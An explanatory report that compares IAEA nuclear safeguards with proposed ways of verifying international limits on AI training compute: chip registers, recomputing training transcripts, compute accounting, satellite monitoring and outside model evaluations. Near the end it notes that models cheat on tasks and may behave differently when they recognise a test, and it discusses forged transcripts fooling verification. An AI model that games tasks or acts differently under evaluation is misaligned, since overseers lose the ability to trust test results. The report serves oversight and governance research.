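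An agreement with the United States later that year froze plutonium production but postponed inspection of the two sites by at least five years. Fischer interprets this as an American decision to accept uncertainty about past production in order to stop further production. That was a defensible choice, but ten years after the declaration, the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* stated that the agency still could not verify it. By then North Korea had also disabled the seals and cameras at its declared plants.

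Measured in significant quantities, South Africa's discrepancy was about four, over 300 times North Korea's declared plutonium. The IAEA could still reach a favourable conclusion about South Africa because it could keep asking for records and visiting sites until the figures made sense.

### The Additional Protocol

Iraq had shown the same weakness in the system. It ran a secret nuclear weapons programme that the IAEA failed to detect, partly because inspectors concentrated on the material and places a country had declared. In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, a review of how to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. The agency could introduce some of the measures under its existing agreements, but the rest required new legal powers, which it set out in the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

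Countries that accept the Additional Protocol must declare some activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for enrichment machines, and give inspectors access to more places, often at short notice. This makes an undeclared plant harder to hide, because the country must hide its suppliers, equipment and research as well as its uranium. But a government can still refuse an inspection, as North Korea did, and because the protocol is voluntary, one with something to hide may never accept it.

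Inspectors can't search a whole country, so the IAEA lists the technical routes by which the country could obtain enough material for a weapon. One route is to divert spent fuel from a declared store, secretly extract the plutonium at a declared plant, and turn it into metal at an undeclared site. Inspectors need to detect only one of these steps, because the country has to complete them all. If they had an independent 30% chance of detecting each step, they would have a 66% chance of detecting at least one. The calculation doesn't apply if the country uses a route that isn't on the list, such as buying plutonium abroad.

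Environmental samples can reveal an undeclared site long after work there has ended. Inspectors found uranium particles at three sites that Iran had not declared. The IAEA later said that Iran had tried to clean up the sites, and had either not explained the particles or given explanations that were not technically credible. The agency concluded that the sites had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The particles were strong evidence that Iran's declarations had been incomplete, but inspectors found them too late to stop the work.

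### What the IAEA concludes each year

The IAEA publishes conclusions for each country every year, and their wording depends on how much it could check. The most favourable is the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a country remained in peaceful activities. A country can receive it only if it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material, and an Additional Protocol. The IAEA must also have found no sign that the country had diverted declared material, misused declared plants or kept undeclared material or activities.

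For 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 countries:

| Legal arrangement | Countries | What the IAEA could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 137 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75; a conclusion about declared material only in 61 |
| Comprehensive agreement without the protocol | 45 | Not eligible for the broader conclusion |
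| Agreement covering particular items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary agreement (China, France, Russia, UK, US) | 5 | Safeguarded material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreements allow |

The wording for the last two groups comes from Nuclear Engineering International. The conclusions for those eight countries don't cover material outside safeguards, so the conclusion for India is consistent with its having nuclear weapons.

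Even the broader conclusion is a judgement based on finding no sign of a violation, so its strength depends on how thoroughly the IAEA could search. In 1992 inspectors found no evidence of nuclear testing at Vastrap, although they had probably stood in a shed built over a test shaft. The protocol makes inspectors more likely to find hidden sites, but no inspection can prove that a country has none.

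For some countries with little nuclear material, the IAEA has very limited evidence even about declared stocks. Under an older standard agreement, these countries don't have to submit an initial report, and the IAEA's right to verify is suspended. The IAEA acknowledges that this "significantly affected" its ability to draw a credible conclusion.

The IAEA can also withhold a conclusion. According to an EU statement to the agency's board, the IAEA could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had previously declared at several of its nuclear facilities.

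## Proposals to verify AI compute: what carries over from arms control

No treaty yet limits the computing used for AI, but since 2023 researchers have designed several systems that could check compliance with one. Most borrow from arms control. Companies or governments would declare their chips and what they did with them, and inspectors would test samples of what they declared.

### Shavit's design

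*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a design that many later ones build on. An international directory would record the owner of every AI chip from the factory onwards. At random moments, on average once every ten days in Shavit's example, firmware built into each chip would save a snapshot of whatever part of a model was in its memory. It would also store a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the snapshot later. The owner would keep a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings, and copies of the parameters saved at regular intervals.

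Inspectors would pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes. The owner would then have to produce the transcript of the run behind each snapshot. A government could inspect its own companies this way, and an international body could inspect governments.

Inspectors need to examine more chips if the owner has more of them, and fewer if the rule covers only very large runs. Shavit calculates that if an owner has 100,000 H100s, inspectors need to examine about 770 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching a run well above 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. To catch runs the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, they need to examine about 24,000 a year.

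Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could check the whole world for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 checks a year per inspector. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a more recent figure of 20.2 million chips. At the same speed per chip, that would take about 470 inspectors, which is still a modest agency. But if the limit had to fall sixfold a year to keep pace with better training methods, at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, the agency would need nearly 17,000 inspectors after two years.

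In 2023 only parts of this system existed. Some chips may already have had the necessary security features, but many of the hundreds of thousands in use did not. Nobody had a proven way to tell a genuine transcript from a forged one.

### Later designs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that organisations declare which large clusters of chips they own and how they use them. A government or third party would then check that the declared work happened as described, that it complied with the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and that there were no undeclared clusters. Anyone trying to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so the system would be only about as strong as that check.

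Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. In principle, inspectors could use any one of them for all four checks.

| Layer | Evidence | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Limited versions exist, but probably not secure enough against a state |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
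| Sensors and recomputation | Power and other readings, and repeated samples of declared work | Needs new sensors, secure computers and better analysis |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Could start soon, but may not work if few people know |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers from staff | Could start soon, but staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources and intercepted communications | States do this already, but others can't easily check the findings |

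They think the first three could probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. The other three depend on how many people would have to keep a secret. OpenAI's GPT-4 report lists 287 contributors and Google's Gemini report lists 1,254, so a project of that size would be hard to keep secret. A smaller, carefully chosen team might keep the secret, especially if AI systems did more of the work.

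Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, separate what inspectors could do immediately from what needs years of research. Inspectors could already visit data centres, count the declared chips and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. Most of the other methods aren't ready. One that looks fairly close to ready would limit the flow of data between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the site. The site could still answer users' questions in text, but the connections between groups would be too slow for a large training run. Inspectors could check this limit without seeing any of the company's code.

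Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, including a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They say the report combines a register of chip locations with inspections of chip factories and data centres, cameras, monitoring devices on and beside the chips, and approval before training. They list cryptographic proof of training among its methods, but do not list repeating declared work.

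The strictest of the eight is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would require continuous on-site checks of all chip use at declared sites. If the treaty's technical body couldn't rule out prohibited work on some chips, the owner would have to switch them off, and the body would keep checking that they stayed off.

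Two proposals from 2026 try to make verification more practical. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster as raw evidence of its use. The two sides would not need a processor that both trust, which was one of the harder requirements of earlier designs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud companies report each customer's compute twice a year to the American export-control agency or an accredited auditor, with bills and usage records to support the figures.

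Cloud reports are the closest of these ideas to ordinary business practice, since a company that rents out chips has to track their use to bill customers. But a customer could divide a job among several providers, so the providers would have to share information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points to another gap, as some organisations run their own chips and have no provider to report on them.

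### One training run through verification

Suppose a company has 20,000 H100s in one data centre, and a treaty forbids unapproved training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. The company has approval for one run, and inspectors want to know whether it did another in the same 90 days.

1. The company gives inspectors a register of its 20,000 chips. They choose some serial numbers at random and confirm that those chips are where the register puts them.
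2. The company declares the run. Its model has 200 billion active parameters and it used 30 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It has stored a transcript, and it gave the inspectors hashes of the data and settings before training began, so it can't rewrite them to fit the result.
3. The inspectors divide the transcript into 1,000 segments and choose ten. For each one, a separate group of computers loads the parameters from the start of the segment, repeats the training on the same data, and compares the result with the parameters the company recorded at the end.
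4. The inspectors add up all the work the company has declared and compare it with what the chips could have done. Power readings help them to check the total.

The order of the second and third steps matters for the same reason as in a New START inspection, where the hosts had to hand over their list of warheads before the inspectors chose a missile. Rerunning the ten segments takes 1% of the original compute, which 1,000 H100s could do in about ten days. Small differences in the chips' arithmetic build up, so the results won't match exactly and the inspectors have to allow some tolerance.

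Both sides have to trust the computers that repeat the work. In the design by Baker and colleagues, the inspectors supply and operate these computers, while the company controls the room and everything that leaves it. The computers receive the company's data and parameters and ideally output only a verdict.

In the fourth step, the accounts might look like this, if the chips trained at 40% of their 16-bit peak:

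| Use | Chip-days |
|---|---|
| Declared training run | 1,040,000 |
| Serving users | 600,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 100,000 |
| Not accounted for | 60,000 |
| Total (20,000 chips for 90 days) | 1,800,000 |

At the same speed, 60,000 chip-days is about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the treaty limit. If the other rows are right, the company didn't have enough compute left for a run that exceeded the limit.

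The inspectors can test some of those rows with power sensors, because idle chips use much less electricity than busy ones. The training row is harder to check. If the chips really ran at 50% of their peak, the declared run took only about 830,000 chip-days, which leaves 210,000 chip-days for something else. Together with the 60,000 unaccounted for, that is enough for 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the limit. The inspectors therefore need their own estimate of how fast the declared run should have gone. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, although undeclared work should also raise power use above what the declared work requires.

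Recomputation is vulnerable to forged transcripts. Researchers have already found ways to fool early methods for checking transcripts, and Shavit points out that a state might be willing to spend more on a forgery than the original run cost. Inspectors could make forgery riskier by keeping some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

### What it would cost

The running costs come from pausing to save snapshots, storing the transcripts, and using computers to repeat the samples. Shavit expects these costs to grow with the amount of compute. He doesn't estimate the total but notes that companies would accept a 1% increase in costs much more easily than a 20% increase.

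Equipment could cost far more, because owners might have to replace their existing chips if the security features turned out to be flawed. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External sensors would be cheaper, but precise accounts might require making and installing millions of them, one for every chip. Using one sensor per rack would reduce the number but make the readings less precise.

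Research funding has been tiny by comparison. Baker and colleagues report grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for secure monitoring processors attached to AI chips, and an expected $2–10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms in general. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the American government to speed up the work so that the technology exists if countries decide they need it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that states would probably not accept checks on AI as costly as those on nuclear weapons, because they treat AI security as a lower priority, though this could change as the risks become more pressing.

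### Counting chips

In some ways, chips are well suited to a treaty that counts them. They are expensive, they can carry permanent serial numbers, and very few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at those companies' factories could see nearly every new AI chip before anyone bought it. New START inspectors lacked this advantage because each country built its own missiles.

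But there are far more chips than missiles, and owners can easily resell and move them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, outsiders can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million with no known owner. If those were all H100s, they could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, enough for 300 training runs at the EU's threshold.

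Counting chips is also less informative than counting missiles. Inspectors could look under a missile's nose cone to see how many warheads it carried, but a chip looks the same whether it is training a model or serving customers. The nearest equivalent to that inspection is recomputing a sample of the declared work, which is much harder.

### Balancing the accounts

Comparing declared work with chip capacity resembles the IAEA's material balance, but it is easier because chip-hours can't be stored, so there is no opening or closing stock to measure. The number of chips and the length of the period are also known exactly, if the register is right.

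The uncertainty comes from converting chip-hours into FLOP. As in a large plutonium plant, a small percentage error in the total can conceal a large amount. If inspectors could measure a company's total compute with a standard error of 1%, they could reliably detect a discrepancy of 3.3% by the IAEA's usual rule. For the company with 20,000 chips, that is about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For OpenAI, whose chips at the end of 2025 could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, it is about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for sixteen training runs at the EU's threshold.

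Whether that is good enough depends on the limit an agreement sets on training compute. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, four draft agreements specify a limit above which training would be banned, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At OpenAI, a balance with a 1% error would work well for the highest of these limits but be nearly useless for the lowest.

The IAEA doesn't have this disagreement, because physics determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs. Eight kilograms of plutonium will still be a significant quantity in ten years, but 10²⁵ FLOP will probably train a much better model then than it does today. Baker and colleagues accept that no system could keep a given ability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models while governments learn what those models can do and prepare defences. For that purpose, a compute limit can rise with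 the size of the largest training runs, which makes measurement easier.

A missed violation is also harder to correct later with AI than with nuclear material. Stolen plutonium has a physical location, and the thief can use it only once. A secret training run produces a file, which its owner can copy without causing a shortage in the next year's accounts. Inspectors could still find the run if the company had kept old logs, much as the IAEA reconstructed fifteen years of South African uranium production, but they would not learn how many copies of the model existed.

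### Inspection and secrecy

An inspector in a data centre can count the chips, check their seals and confirm that nobody has built a hidden room. These are familiar tasks for the IAEA and require no new technology. But the inspector learns almost nothing about what the chips are doing. Surprise visits also help less than at a missile base, because changing the warheads on a missile takes time and equipment, whereas an operator can stop one program and start another in seconds. Inspectors therefore have to rely on records made while the work was going on.

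Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, see a deeper difference from arms control, which is that AI has no comparable measurement of whether a system will cause harm. Under a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Experts on both sides could agree on what the instrument showed. The lack of such a measurement for AI is a strong objection to any treaty that bans models for being dangerous. It applies less to a treaty that limits training compute, since experts could agree on whether a repeated calculation matched the original.

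Secrecy limits what inspectors can see in both fields. New START let the hosts cover their warheads as long as inspectors could still count them. Hashes and jointly secured computers serve a similar purpose for AI by letting inspectors check a training run without reading the company's data. But AI checks have to protect much more information. A New START inspector needed one number, while repeating part of a training run requires the model's parameters, data and code. Someone who stole a warhead design would still need plutonium, but someone who stole the parameters would have a working model.

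Declarations of chip ownership are less sensitive, because a list of data centres doesn't help a competitor build a model. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this information could have been used to target them. Shavit suggests that companies that refused inspectors entry could instead remove the storage from randomly chosen chips and send the chips to a neutral site.

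Military computing would be the hardest case. North Korea kept the IAEA out of two sites by calling them military, and governments that train models for their armed forces could use the same excuse, sometimes with good reason. The draft treaty allows checks to vary by site, depending on how sensitive each site is and how likely it is to do AI work. That might make governments more willing to sign, but the sites they most want to keep hidden may also be the most important to check.

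### Remote monitoring and undeclared sites

Satellites can monitor large data centres without anyone's permission. Images of the cooling equipment at Colossus 2 exposed an exaggerated power claim within days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s. They base this mainly on a test by Clymer, whose image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites use the same kind of cooling as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

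Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single test is weak evidence for a general limit. Intelligence agencies may also do better, but the figure is still uncomfortably high. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could perform 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, three times the EU's threshold. Several smaller sites might also train one model together, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

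Electricity records could help if the host country shared them, but they don't identify AI either. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power day and night. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which draw hundreds of megawatts. Chips could also show their location by how quickly they respond to servers in known places. This would work without inspectors, but only if nobody could extract the secret key that each chip uses to identify itself.

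Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can look for secret nuclear plants through their equipment suppliers. Inspectors could look for secret AI sites through chip factories in the same way, and this would probably work better because there are so few factories. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, a secret site could contain only older or smuggled chips and would fall further behind the declared sites each year.

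That would reassure a government worried about the most advanced models, but would do less for one worried about a fixed level of danger, because old chips become more useful as training methods improve. If methods became six times more efficient each year, 1,000 old chips could do after two years what had taken 36,000. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of a treaty. They think inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 H100s that nobody was trying to hide, but could not rule out hidden ones with 10,000 to 100,000. Whistleblowers might reveal some of the hidden sites, since people have to build and maintain them.

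### Testing the models themselves

Even perfect records of chip use would not show what a model can do, so the proposals by Shavit and by Baker and colleagues both include tests of the finished model. In 2026, without any treaty, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies.

Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in mid-September, with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Faculty's evaluators will have access similar to an Anthropic employee's. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a White House document promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The document didn't specify how the reviews should work, and no law requires them. The EU's AI Act only recommends that large developers use outside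 evaluators.

The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about publication. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. But Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators at work and stopping evaluators from working at two companies at once.

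Both companies dispute at least part of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it removes confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the full text, and that evaluators may disclose whether OpenAI made major cuts. Under the terms OpenAI describes, an evaluator can at least warn readers that something is missing, while a new evaluator who needs Anthropic's approval may not be able to publish at all.

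The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much outside investigators can depend on a company's cooperation. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit organisations that study AI risks, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted some information from their report. METR and Redwood said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they said they had considered, while writing, whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. IAEA inspectors depend on cooperation too, but they can cite a legal agreement when a country refuses.

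Evaluators also have financial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. NPR reports that Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools. METR takes no payment from AI companies but has disclosed that it receives free computing and access to unreleased models. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

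Evaluators often get too little time as well. SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release but received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests and published the shortfall, so readers can take it into account when judging the findings.

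Tests of AI models have improved less than access to the models. Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't pursue hidden long-term goals when they cheat on a task. But he also said that test results may be a poor guide to how a model behaves outside the test. Unlike a missile under inspection, a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and models are getting better at recognising them.

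Direct tests can still show what a model is able to do, which compute totals leave uncertain. If evaluators watch a model complete a difficult cyberattack, they know it can do so, regardless of its training compute. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with a different harness or more attempts. Evaluators also need to know that the model they test is the one the company uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tested model and the company's model in a secure part of the chip that can confirm whether their parameters match, though existing chips may not be secure enough to resist an attack by a state.

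None of this helps evaluators with a model that the company doesn't show them. The chip accounts could make the tests more useful here. If the models that evaluators had seen had used only half of the company's training compute, the evaluators could ask what the other half had produced.
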